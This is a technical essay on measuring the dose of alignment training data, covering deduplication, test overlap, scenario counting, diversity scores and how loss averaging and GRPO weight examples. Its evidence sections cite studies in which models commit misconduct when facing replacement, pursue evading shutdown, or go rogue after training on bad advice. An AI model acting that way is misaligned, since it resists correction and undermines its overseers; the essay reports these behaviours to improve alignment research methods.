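A sweep trains models on several doses of the same data. A team can deduplicate the whole corpus once and draw every dose from what remains, or draw each dose from the raw corpus and deduplicate it separately. The two methods produce different dose-response curves because large samples contain more copies than small ones.

Suppose that corpus A consists of 2,500 groups of four near-copies, as it does at the 0.85 threshold, and that each distinct chat adds 0.01 points to an honesty score. The true dose-response curve is then a straight line.

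| Share of the corpus drawn | Chats drawn from the raw corpus | Distinct chats left | Gain in honesty | Chats drawn after deduplicating first | Gain in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 1.0 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 860 | 8.6 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,344 | 23.4 | 1,250 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 2,500 | 25.0 | 2,500 | 25.0 |

Deduplicating first gives the straight line. With the other method, the last 5,000 chats drawn contain only 156 new ones, so a plot of the gain against the chats drawn will show a plateau after 5,000. A researcher who sees it may wrongly conclude that the model has learned all it can about honesty.

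Plotting the gain against the number of distinct chats would fix this example, but it would not work for a corpus with groups of unequal size. Suppose half of the 10,000 chats fall into 50 groups of 100 near-copies and the other half are all different. Deduplicating a random draw of 100 chats would leave about 32 from the groups and 50 others. The groups would make up 39% of this small dose but 1% of the full deduplicated corpus, so the content of the data would change along with its amount.

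A pilot run on a small sample can also appear free of duplicates even though the full run will contain them. Penedo and colleagues simulated a 20-trillion-token dataset in which every document occurs 100 times. Almost every document was unique in a random sample of 1 billion tokens, but most occurred several times in a sample of 1 trillion.

Deduplicating first is usually better for an experiment. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, gives as the main reason that developers can then control which texts are repeated and how often. Drawing doses from the raw corpus is still useful for estimating what a team would gain by buying more text from the same generator. If the generator has started repeating itself, the plateau correctly shows that more of its text would add little, and the remedy is better prompts.

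### Overlap between training and test scenarios

Duplicates that appear in both the training data and the test inflate the measured response. Lee and colleagues found near-copies in the training data for 4.6% of the validation documents in C4 and 14.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. An existing model trained on another news dataset had a perplexity of 10.1 on validation texts with near-copies in its training data and 23.6 on the rest.

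In a sweep, the inflation can grow with the dose. For example, a model might behave honestly on 60% of new dilemmas, whatever the dose, and on 95% of dilemmas it met in training. If a small dose overlaps with 2% of the test and a large dose with 30%, the model will score 60.7% and 70.5%. The score rises by about ten points although the model behaves no better in new situations.

Standard checks compare word sequences. Beam's developers removed any training document that contained at least 30% of the 13-token sequences in a test item. Such checks don't catch rewritten questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found rewritten programming tests in Olmo 3's training data and applied several published methods to them. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the tests.

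Training on rewritten test questions can raise accuracy as much as training on exact copies. Researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 125 of the 250 questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 87%, whether the model trained on the original questions or on rewritten versions, and the gain was just as large on the 125 questions they had held back. Training on ordinary examples with similar embeddings barely helped. Accuracy did not improve on a related test of detective stories, but this is weak evidence because the model scored close to chance on that test throughout.

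A more realistic experiment replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with rewritten MuSR questions. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the held-back questions than models trained without the replacements. For Olmo, part of the gap came from a decline in the comparison model. Rewritten logic puzzles, however, gave almost no benefit and sometimes lowered scores.

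These results affect how to interpret experiments on model values whose training data was built from the test. Tice and colleagues generated their alignment documents around some of their test questions, so scores on those questions are poor evidence about unfamiliar situations. Scores on the other questions are better evidence, but the MuSR results suggest that a model can also learn what all the questions in a test have in common. A test that different people wrote from different prompts would be more convincing.

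Overlap between training and validation data can reverse a comparison between models. Tirumala and colleagues found that validation sets drawn from the web were very close to the training data, and that models with lower perplexity on those sets did slightly worse on more reliable measures of ability.

When a scenario occurs in both the training and test sets, teams should keep the test question and remove the training text, as Lee and colleagues did. They should do this before drawing any doses, so that the same filter applies to every dose. *DecomposeRL* removes training claims with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to a test claim, a stricter definition of a duplicate than the 0.70 it uses within the training data. For value data, a lower threshold against the test set may be wiser, because losing a few extra stories does little harm, while a missed overlap can create a false effect.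 But if the threshold is too low, an experiment on honesty will lose all its stories about honesty.

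## Count distinct scenarios

To count scenarios, someone has to look at the decision in each text, because removing near-duplicates isn't enough. A chat about a charity's meals and an article about a school's exam results share few words, and their embeddings may be far apart, but both can present the same choice. Two chats can also present different choices even if they match except for one sentence.

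A workable rule is that two texts present the same scenario if they have the same conflict of values, the same options and the same stakes. In the food charity example, honesty towards donors conflicts with loyalty to the director, the assistant can correct the figure or leave it alone, and a grant is at stake. The table applies the rule to some invented variations.

| Variation | What changes | Same scenario? |
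|---|---|---|
| A school counts some exam passes twice, and the head wants to keep the figure because a grant depends on it | Only the setting | Yes |
| The assistant made the mistake and nobody has noticed | The conflict, now honesty against self-protection | No |
| An auditor has invited the assistant to report errors directly | The options, which now include going over the director's head | No |
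| The figure is the number of meals tested for nuts | The stakes, since someone could be harmed | No |
| The draft is an exercise for new staff that no donor will read | The conflict, which disappears | No |

Two chats that differ only in the assistant's choice share a scenario. If the assistant corrects the figure in one and leaves it alone in the other, the chats are examples of opposite behavior, so a team should count the good and bad versions separately.

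The rule doesn't specify how finely to describe a conflict. "Honesty against loyalty" would merge hundreds of situations, while "4,000 meals against a grant" would separate nearly all of them. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful middle level. In its method, a model writes its own alignment training data, starting from a document that describes how it should behave. The model first writes each choice in at most a dozen words, giving what an honest actor does and what that actor might do instead, without naming a setting or a role. Two choices are the same if one sentence can describe both. For example, "Corrects an inflated figure vs leaves it because funding depends on it" covers both the charity and the school.

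### A coding procedure

Two people, or a person and a model, can code a corpus like this:

1. Write down the rule, with a few borderline cases and how to decide them.
2. Summarise the choice in each text in one sentence, and note the options and stakes.
3. Compare each summary with a growing list of scenarios, and add a new entry if none fits.
4. Draw about 200 pairs of texts, and have two raters judge independently whether each pair presents the same scenario.
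5. Measure their agreement, discuss the disagreements, clarify the rule, and test it on fresh pairs.

It's better to take about half the pairs in step 4 from texts with similar embeddings, where the hard cases are, than to choose them all at random. In corpus A, which has 200 scenarios with 50 tellings each, only 0.5% of random pairs share a scenario, so a rater who answered "different" every time would be right on 99.5% of them.

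Even then, raters will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. Suppose two raters judge 200 pairs.

| | Rater 2: same | Rater 2: different |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: same** | 70 | 15 |
| **Rater 1: different** | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 170 pairs, or 85%. Each answers "same" 42.5% of the time, so two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.425² + 0.575², or 51%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

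κ = (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.69

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. A team that wants a model to do the coding can calculate kappa between the model and each rater. If these values are about as high as the kappa between the raters, the model probably codes as well as another person would.

That still may not be good enough for counting, because rare errors add up over many comparisons. Corpus B has 2,500 scenarios, which form 3.1 million pairs. If a model judge wrongly matched one pair in 1,000 at random, each scenario would have 2.5 false partners on average. A program that grouped each scenario with its matches, and with their matches in turn, would then merge about 90% of the corpus into one group. Comparing each text with a list of the scenarios found so far prevents these chains, but with the same error rate the list would stop at about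 1,250 entries, half the true number. A judge that considers only the few closest entries has fewer chances to make a false match.

Raters also need a rule for doubtful cases. Zhang and colleagues tell the model that screens their situations to drop any that might repeat an earlier one. This makes sense when new situations are easy to generate, but it undercounts the scenarios in an existing corpus. A team could instead code the doubtful cases both ways and report the two totals as a range.

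### Template combinations are not scenarios

A generator can make a few ideas look like thousands of scenarios. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) filled a template from lists of 50 institutions, 40 domains, 8 document types and 7 styles of reasoning, which gives 112,000 combinations. Two more lists, of scopes and signs of credibility, raise the total to about 2.7 million. But every prompt contained the same message, that an AI trained to be a good assistant will come to care about animals and other non-human beings of its own accord.

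The main dataset had 2,500 documents. If the generator picked from the four lists at random, about 2,470 documents had a combination that no earlier one had used, so counting combinations would give nearly as many scenarios as documents. The rule above could give very few, and some texts may present no scenario. For example, a research proposal to test whether pheromone diffusers calm cats in veterinary hospitals promotes concern for animals, but it doesn't need to show anyone facing a dilemma.

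Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately repeated the key phrases and varied the domain so that the model would apply the lesson widely. In one comparison, they trained a model on 2,700 such documents and then on 5,000 unrelated questions and answers. It scored 55.7% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 44.8% for a model trained on documents about urban density from the same pipeline. One message repeated in many settings can therefore have an effect, but its dose is better described as one message told in 2,700 documents than as thousands of scenarios.

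Zhang and colleagues also use a grid, with 12 domains and three sources of trouble: a malicious user, malicious instructions in material the model reads, and the model's own misaligned aims. But they don't treat the 36 cells as scenarios. The model first plans contrasts in behaviour, and it can see its earlier contrasts so that it doesn't repeat them. It then assigns each contrast to one domain and writes a situation around it. This produced 935 seed situations.

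The model then made eight attempts to develop each seed into a pair of tasks, and 7,137 pairs passed its checks. The two tasks in a pair are closely matched but differ in one fact that changes the right response, such as whether someone has authorised an action. Under the three-part rule they are separate scenarios, because authorisation can remove the conflict.

The same dataset can therefore be described as 36 cells, 935 seeds, 7,137 pairs or 14,274 tasks. If no two seeds overlap, it contains at least 1,870 scenarios (two per seed) and at most 14,274. The true number depends on how often the eight attempts at a seed led to the same choice, and finding that out would require coding.

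### Two ways to put a number on variety

A team may want a single figure that lies between the number of scenarios and the number of documents. Survey researchers have a formula for a similar problem. People in the same village often give similar answers, so interviewing 50 people in each of 200 villages gives a less precise average than interviewing one person in each of 10,000 villages. Applied to training data, the formula is:

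Effective documents = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of documents and m is the number of tellings per scenario. ρ (rho) measures how alike the tellings of one scenario are, from 0 if they are no more alike than other texts to 1 if they are interchangeable. The denominator is called the design effect. For corpus A, if ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5, or 25.5, so the 10,000 documents count as about 392 independent ones.

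| ρ | Corpus A (200 scenarios, 50 tellings each) | Corpus B (2,500 scenarios, one telling each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.02 | 5,051 | 2,500 |
| 0.06 | 2,538 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 1,695 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 392 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 200 | 2,500 |

Corpus A has four times as many documents as corpus B, but a ρ of just 0.06 is enough to cancel this advantage.

The formula is unproven for training data. It describes how precisely a sample estimates an average, not how much a model learns. The difference is clear when scenarios have unequal numbers of tellings. In the earlier example of 10,000 chats, half are in 50 groups of 100 near-copies and half are all different. The average group size per chat is 50.5, so the survey formula gives 388 effective chats when ρ is 0.5. Deleting all the grouped chats would raise the figure to 5,000. That is correct for a survey, because large groups distort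 the average, but it would be odd if a model learned 13 times as much from half the data.

A more sensible version applies the formula to each scenario separately and adds the results. Each group of 100 then counts as about 2 chats, and the corpus as 5,099. A team could also estimate ρ from behaviour. If 400 documents about 400 different scenarios had the same effect as all of corpus A, ρ would be 0.49 for that model and that test.

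*The Vendi Score* (2022) proposes a measure that needs no scenario labels, only a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of texts. These similarities form a table, or matrix, with n rows and n columns. The next step is to divide the matrix by n and find its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that add up to 1 here and show how the variation divides into independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

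Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + … + λₙ ln λₙ))

The score is n if no text resembles another and 1 if all are identical. Suppose two of three chats have a similarity of 0.5 and the third resembles neither. The eigenvalues are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, which give a score of 2.75, slightly below the 3 that completely dissimilar chats would get.

For corpus A, the Vendi score is about 2,690 if tellings of the same scenario have a similarity of 0.5 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. This is nearly seven times the 392 from the survey formula. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the original score, which has order 1, to a family of scores in which higher orders give more weight to the most common content. Corpus A scores 755 at order 2 and exactly 392 at infinite order, where only the largest eigenvalue matters. The Vendi score can therefore match the survey formula, but it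 means little unless the team reports its order.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 measures, including the Vendi score, on whether they respond to three aspects of diversity: how many categories a dataset has, how evenly the items are spread across them, and how different the categories are. Graph Entropy, which first builds a network from the embeddings, did best overall. The most popular measure, the mean distance between pairs of texts, did worse than several alternatives on all three aspects. With the similarities above, for instance, it barely distinguishes Corpus A, which has a mean distance of 0.998, from a corpus of 10,000 unrelated texts, which has a mean distance of 1.

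Su and colleagues tested the measures on simulated data and on text from Wikipedia topics, not on value conflicts. Embeddings of whole documents are likely to reflect a text's topic more than its dilemma, so they would separate the charity from the school and merge two tasks that differ in one decisive fact. A team could instead embed the one-sentence summaries from the coding procedure, then check whether pairs the raters called the same have more similar embeddings than pairs they called different.

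### Evidence on variety and volume

There is reasonable evidence that variety helps, but the studies vary prompts, topics or settings, and none counts scenarios by a rule like the one above. The closest thing to a controlled test concerns facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on generated documents that treat a false claim as true, for example that cakes are usually baked at 450°F. They varied the number of different prompts used to write the documents while keeping the number of documents at 40,000. At the lowest setting, every document paraphrased a single description.

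Variety made little difference when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but it greatly improved the models' use of the fact in tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. If values work the same way, a team that tests honesty only with direct questions could wrongly conclude that retellings are as good as new scenarios.

The same study varied the number of distinct documents while keeping the number of training steps constant. For the more plausible facts, a much smaller set of documents worked about as well when it was repeated more often. For one very implausible fact, belief was 80% when the model was trained on 40,000 documents once, but 50% when it was trained on 2,000 documents 20 times. Distinct documents may therefore matter most for values that go against a model's existing tendencies.

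In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) compared four corpora of documents describing AIs that misbehave only in a "quarantine" context, marked by a newly invented token. Three corpora each covered one topic (risky advice, AIs that go rogue, or AIs that help malicious users), and the fourth mixed all three in equal parts. After training a model on these documents, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward harmful advice within the quarantine context, then tested whether the model still behaved well outside it.

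When harmful advice was the only thing rewarded, only the mixed corpus kept misalignment near zero outside the context for every random seed. Even the corpus devoted to risky advice failed at least once, though it presumably had three times as much text on that topic as the mixture. O'Brien and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may need examples of several kinds of misconduct, or a wider range of topics may simply make the documents more varied. If the second is right, more varied documents about risky advice alone should work too. Results differed a lot between seeds, so this evidence is only suggestive.

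Zhang and colleagues tested the opposite change, adding tasks without adding seeds, by training models on one, two, four or eight attempts per seed. The table shows how often a model running a company's email commits misconduct when it faces replacement, and how often models in a separate test pursue goals such as evading shutdown.

| Attempts per seed | Misconduct in the email test | Pursuit of power-seeking goals |
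|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79.1% | 56.6% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 17.1% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 19.7% |

One attempt per seed produced most of the improvement, and going from two to eight added nothing on these tests. This is what we'd expect if retelling old scenarios teaches little. But misconduct in the email test was already close to zero, and the original 935 seeds may have been more than enough. A better test would compare 117 seeds with eight task pairs each against 935 seeds with one pair each. Both sets would have about 935 pairs, and we could build both from the existing data.

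Repeating the same examples also seems to add little. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had an average misalignment rate of 31.9% after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on bad conduct and 33.5% after three.

The main evidence against the need for variety comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with health conversations and rewarded good conduct in them. The model did better than a compute-matched model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points, although the model did significantly worse on one.

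This shows that good conduct can spread from one domain to others, but one domain can contain many scenarios. For their full dataset, Jagadeesh and colleagues combined 12 domains with 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and asked for situations with competing values or interests. A health-only dataset built this way could cover a wide range of conflicts within a narrow range of settings. The animal-welfare corpus, by contrast, has one message across a wide range of settings.

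Varied surroundings may help even when the request stays the same. Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement learning chats about harmful requests and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts, the instructions a developer gives before a conversation. They left the users' messages unchanged, and the tools weren't useful for the requests. The model's conduct in staged dilemmas improved faster, by a small but significant margin. Adding an irrelevant tool doesn't create a new scenario, so counting scenarios would miss its contribution. However, some of the new system prompts did change the conflict, because they described circumstances in which helping might be acceptable.

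### Scenarios differ in strength

A plain count gives every scenario the same weight, but some examples have far more influence than others. Paulo and colleagues got misalignment rates from 20% to 60% depending on which 5% of their bad advice they used.

The difference extends beyond a few outliers. The researchers ranked the examples by estimated influence, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. The most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, the least influential produced about 20 points less, and the groups in between mostly followed the ranking. Training on only the least influential 1% barely raised misalignment, even after repeating the examples enough to match the number of steps in a full run. The most influential 1%, repeated the same way, restored most of the misalignment.

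Training for good conduct produces similar differences. Kutasov and colleagues generated staged dilemmas and trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused to do anything unethical. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When they trained on responses with more open reasoning about ethics, misconduct fell to about 3%. The pattern was similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

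The model that generates the documents also matters. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same template to three language models and trained on 1,000 documents from each. Scores on the animal-welfare test were 46.7% with documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% with Grok-4-Fast.

Weighting each scenario by its influence is a limited remedy because the weights don't transfer well between models. In Paulo and colleagues' data on car advice, the influence rankings of most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from different training seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. The researchers also calculated influence from a model's answers to the test questions, so a dose weighted this way would include some information about the response. Qualities that a reader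 can judge, such as how wrong or overconfident the advice is, were only moderately related to influence.

Plain counts are still useful when every dose is a random draw from the same pool, because differences in strength then tend to average out. How well they average out depends on the number of scenarios, and we can use the design effect here because it measures the precision of an average. The table shows the typical error in a dose's average strength, assuming that the strength of individual documents has a standard deviation equal to its mean and that ρ is 0.5, since tellings of a strong scenario tend to be strong too.

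| Dose | Documents | Effective documents | Typical error in average strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, 50 tellings each | 500 | 20 | 23% |
| 500 scenarios, 1 telling each | 500 | 500 | 4% |
| 200 scenarios, 50 tellings each | 10,000 | 392 | 5% |

With only 10 scenarios, no number of extra tellings could bring the error below 22%. The lowest doses in a sweep usually have the fewest scenarios, so their results depend most on which scenarios the team drew. To reveal this error, the team has to draw several sets of scenarios for each small dose and train a model on each set, because training on the same set with several random seeds doesn't reveal it.

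## Separate conversation length from dose

Two chats about the same scenario can give a model different amounts of training if one is longer. Suppose the assistant refuses to leave the food charity's figure alone in both chats, but its reply is 100 tokens in one and 900 in the other. The longer reply may count nine times as much as the shorter one or the same, depending on how the training program averages the loss.

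### Two ways to average the loss

Before each gradient step, the program combines the losses on all the trained tokens in a batch into one number. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an open model from NVIDIA, gives formulas for two ways of doing this. Let a batch contain B conversations, where conversation i has nᵢ trained tokens whose losses add up to sᵢ.

Token-averaged loss = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_B) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_B)

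Example-averaged loss = (s₁/n₁ + s₂/n₂ + … + s_B/n_B) / B

Token averaging divides each token's loss by the total number of trained tokens in the batch, so a conversation's weight is its share of those tokens. Example averaging first averages the loss within each conversation. Every conversation in a batch of B then has a weight of 1/B, and a token in a long conversation weighs less than a token in a short one.

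The table shows the results of both formulas for a batch of two replies. One has 900 tokens and an average loss of 1.0 per token, and the other has 100 tokens and an average loss of 2.0 per token.

| | Token-averaged | Example-averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for the batch | 1,100 / 1,000 = 1.10 | (1.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.50 |
| Weight of the 900-token reply | 90% | 50% |
| Weight of the 100-token reply | 10% | 50% |
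| Weight of one token in the 900-token reply | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| Weight of one token in the 100-token reply | 0.10% | 0.50% |

The gradient uses the same weighting as the loss, so this line of code determines the unit of dose, whatever unit the researchers report. For example, if 10% of the chats in a mixture are about honesty and have 900-token replies, while the rest are ordinary chats with 100-token replies, the honesty chats get 50% of the weight in a token-averaged loss but 10% in an example-averaged one.

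Length matters less when every example in a batch is equally long. Doubling the length of every reply doesn't change any example's weight under either formula, and the gradient stays about the same size. Longer replies then add gradient steps only if the program packs several chats into each row. Suppose one dataset has 1,000 chats of 200 tokens and another has 1,000 chats of 1,500 tokens. With 32 chats per batch, both take 32 steps. With eight packed rows of 4,096 tokens per batch and no chat split between rows, the short chats take 7 steps and the long ones take 63.

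Packing can also fit a small dataset into a tiny fraction of one batch. In its first stage of fine-tuning, *Nemotron 3 Super* used batches of 64 rows with 256,000 tokens each. All 1,000 short chats would fill about 1% of one such batch.

Developers disagree on which average works better, and the answer seems to depend on the task. *LongWriter* (2024), which trained models to write more than 10,000 words at a time, got worse results on long outputs with example averaging. *Nemotron 3 Super* had the opposite problem. The model got markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output, and adding a second stage with example averaging fixed this. Much value data also has a long input and a short output, such as a long description of a situation followed by a brief refusal or correction.

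### A bug that changed the unit

For a time, the amount of memory on a researcher's graphics card could change the unit of dose. Large batches need a lot of memory, so programs often process a batch in smaller pieces and add up the gradients before changing the weights. In an example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, four pieces of eight examples act as a batch of 32.

Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) explains that the error arose because many programs averaged over the tokens within each piece and then averaged the results, which gives every piece the same weight however many tokens it has. The 900-token and 100-token replies were weighted nine to one if they were in the same piece, but equally if each was in its own. A researcher who used smaller pieces to save memory could therefore switch from token averaging to example averaging without knowing it.

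One researcher had noticed the problem in 2021, but it became widely known only in October 2024, when Unsloth and Hugging Face corrected their software. The corrected software divides the summed loss by the number of trained tokens in the whole batch. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, describes the same problem and a different fix, which is to sum the losses without dividing. With that fix, a batch with more trained tokens produces a larger gradient.

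Some services now make this choice an explicit setting. Fireworks AI's training interface can divide the gradient by the number of trained tokens, which is the default, or by the number of sequences. A report on model values should state which average the run used, and the software version if the run used gradient accumulation.

### What happens inside a long conversation

Suppose each of the director's messages in the ten-turn food charity chat has 120 tokens and each of the assistant's replies has 180. The number of trained tokens depends on which replies the program trains on.

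*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a model that differ in this way. One trains on every reply, and the other trains only on the last reply and its reasoning. For the second version, the developers turn each conversation into up to five examples, each ending at a different reply. Splitting the ten-turn chat this way produces examples of 300, 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 tokens. The model then processes 4,500 tokens instead of 1,500, although it still trains on each reply once. If the program uses example averaging, the chat also gets five times as much weight as before.

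A limit of 1,280 tokens would truncate the chat before the last reply begins. Training on every reply would then lose 180 of 900 trained tokens, while training only on the last reply of the original chat would lose all its trained tokens, even though the chat would still count as an example.

The saved transcript may also differ from what the model reads. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chat format removes the reasoning from earlier turns whenever the user sends a new message. When the model trains on the fifth reply, its context includes the first four answers but not the reasoning that led to them. Conversations with tools also contain the results those tools return. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) masks these results along with the user's messages, so an episode could contain a 5,000-token spreadsheet and only 60 trained tokens.

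Even trained tokens can be mostly filler. Suppose the assistant spends four replies of 215 tokens on the layout of the report and one reply of 40 tokens on the false figure. Only 4.4% of the trained tokens concern the value judgement. Dividing the loss on each turn by the number of tokens in that turn would help. If the turns then have equal weight, the 40-token reply gets 20% of the weight in the conversation's loss. *Megrez2 Technical Report* (2025) divides the loss this way and reports that it made the model considerably more accurate, especially in complex conversations.

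Filler changes the model less than its length suggests, because tokens the model already predicts well produce little gradient. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that a small group of hard tokens provided most of the learning signal in fine-tuning on long reasoning. After training, the average loss on important reasoning words was still 1.53 for one data source and 1.78 for another, well above the average for all tokens. But easy tokens still count in the denominator when the loss is averaged over tokens, so they reduce the weight of the sentence that matters.

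*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) deals with this by sorting trained tokens into groups, such as answers, citations and prose, and balancing the loss between them. A values team could make the sentences that state or justify a decision their own group, if raters can agree on which sentences those are.

### When to count episodes instead of turns or tokens

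An episode is the better unit when its turns depend on one another. In the ten-turn chat, the fifth refusal teaches the model to hold its position after four attempts to change its mind. Splitting the chat into five separate examples with no history would keep all 900 trained tokens but lose that lesson.

Early turns can also determine later ones. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes how models guess at missing information and then stick to those guesses in later turns. An assistant that accepts the director's figure in its first reply may keep defending it for the same reason. If the assistant gives in for three replies and corrects the figure in the fourth, training on every reply also teaches the model to give in. The team should mask the first three replies or count the chat as a mixed example.

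Turns are a sensible unit when each one contains a separate decision, as when a user asks about five unrelated dilemmas in one session. Tokens work better for articles and other continuous text, which have no natural unit smaller than the document and where training covers all the text. For a conversation about a single dilemma, the number of episodes is usually the best main figure to report, alongside the number of turns and trained tokens.

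Weighting turns automatically by their loss is risky for value data. *ReSURE* (2025) tracks the typical loss at each conversation depth and adjusts the influence of examples that look unreliable. This makes sense if a reply with unusually high loss is probably a mistake. But a reply in which the assistant resists a powerful user may have high loss because it differs from the model's usual behavior, and the data is meant to teach that difference.

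### Dose in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an attempt normally gets one reward, whether it has 100 tokens or 10,000. The natural measure of dose is therefore the number of attempts:

Attempts = prompts × attempts per prompt × passes through the prompts

For 1,000 prompts with 16 attempts each and three passes, that makes 48,000 attempts.

Many attempts teach the model nothing, however. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at each prompt, and the program compares each reward with the average for that group:

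Advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group produces no gradient from its rewards. The table shows how often this happens in groups of 16 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent and each reward depends only on whether the conduct is good.

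| Chance of good conduct per attempt | Groups with 16 equal rewards |
|---|---|
| 50% | Almost none |
| 80% | 3% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 99% | 85% |

The effective dose therefore shrinks as the model improves, even if the number of attempts per step stays the same. A dose-response curve plotted against attempts may flatten for this reason alone. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward and draws new prompts until the batch is full. If each attempt had a 99% chance of good conduct, it would draw nearly seven prompts for every one it kept. A report should give both the number of prompts drawn and the number of groups that produced a gradient.

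Groups with mixed rewards don't count equally either. *DisCO* (2025) shows that removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not make the weights equal. Without the division, a prompt's weight is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. A prompt with 8 successes in 16 attempts then has 4.3 times the weight of a prompt with one success, compared with 2.1 times when the division is kept.

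### How GRPO treats long attempts

GRPO also uses example averaging. It divides the total loss for each attempt by the attempt's length, then averages over the attempts in the group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this creates a bias. Short successful attempts get a stronger push per token, so the model learns to be brief when it is right. Long failed attempts get a weaker penalty per token, so the model's failed attempts can become longer.

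Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the attempt's length and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *DAPO* still divides by the standard deviation, but uses the total number of tokens in the group instead of the attempt's length. Suppose a group has four attempts at the food charity task, with one success and one failure at 100 tokens and one of each at 900 tokens. The advantages are +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, or +0.5 and −0.5 under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's constant is 1,000 in this example. The table gives the size of the push, which is in the positive direction for a success and the negative direction for a failure.

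| Method | Per token, 100-token attempt | Per token, 900-token attempt | Whole 100-token attempt | Whole 900-token attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DAPO | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 0.0125 | 0.1125 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, since other settings also control the overall step size. GRPO gives equal weight to each attempt in a group, while DAPO and Dr. GRPO give equal weight to each token in a group. DAPO's formula gives a token less weight in a group with long attempts, while Dr. GRPO uses the same constant for every group.

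In tests on maths problems, Liu and colleagues found that models trained with GRPO kept writing longer replies after their rewards had nearly stopped improving. Models trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers without reasoning any worse. Liu and colleagues also found that five public implementations of PPO, an older method, divide by reply length, though PPO's formula does not. Published formulas are therefore not a reliable guide to the unit a run used.

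*DAPO* reports that token averaging made training more stable, but it raised the score on a maths competition only from 41 to 42. Discarding groups with equal rewards raised the score from 42 to 50. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compared token and example averaging on two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Token averaging was better for the version that had only been pretrained, while example averaging was mostly better for the version that had also gone through alignment training. Experiments on values often start from an aligned model, but a result on maths may not carry over to them.

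The bias could affect conduct. Under GRPO, a model that reasons its way to misconduct over 900 tokens gets a ninth of the penalty per token that it would get for the same misconduct in 100. An experiment might then show misconduct becoming rarer but more elaborate. Length limits cause a related problem, because penalising every attempt that runs past the limit also penalises sound reasoning for being long. *DAPO* did this by default, and reports that ignoring those attempts instead raised the model's score from 30 to 36.

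### Documents against chats

Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared two formats for teaching concern for animals to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained one model on generated documents and another on questions and answers, with about 2,500 examples in each set. Training covered every token of the documents but only the answers in the other set, which averaged 74 tokens each. By the paper's count, the models trained on 5.12 million and 0.19 million relevant tokens respectively, a ratio of 27 to 1.

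The researchers then fine-tuned both models on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to animals. They tested the models on 26 questions about animal welfare, with 30 runs each.

| Ordinary examples after the value training | Trained on documents | Trained on chats | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

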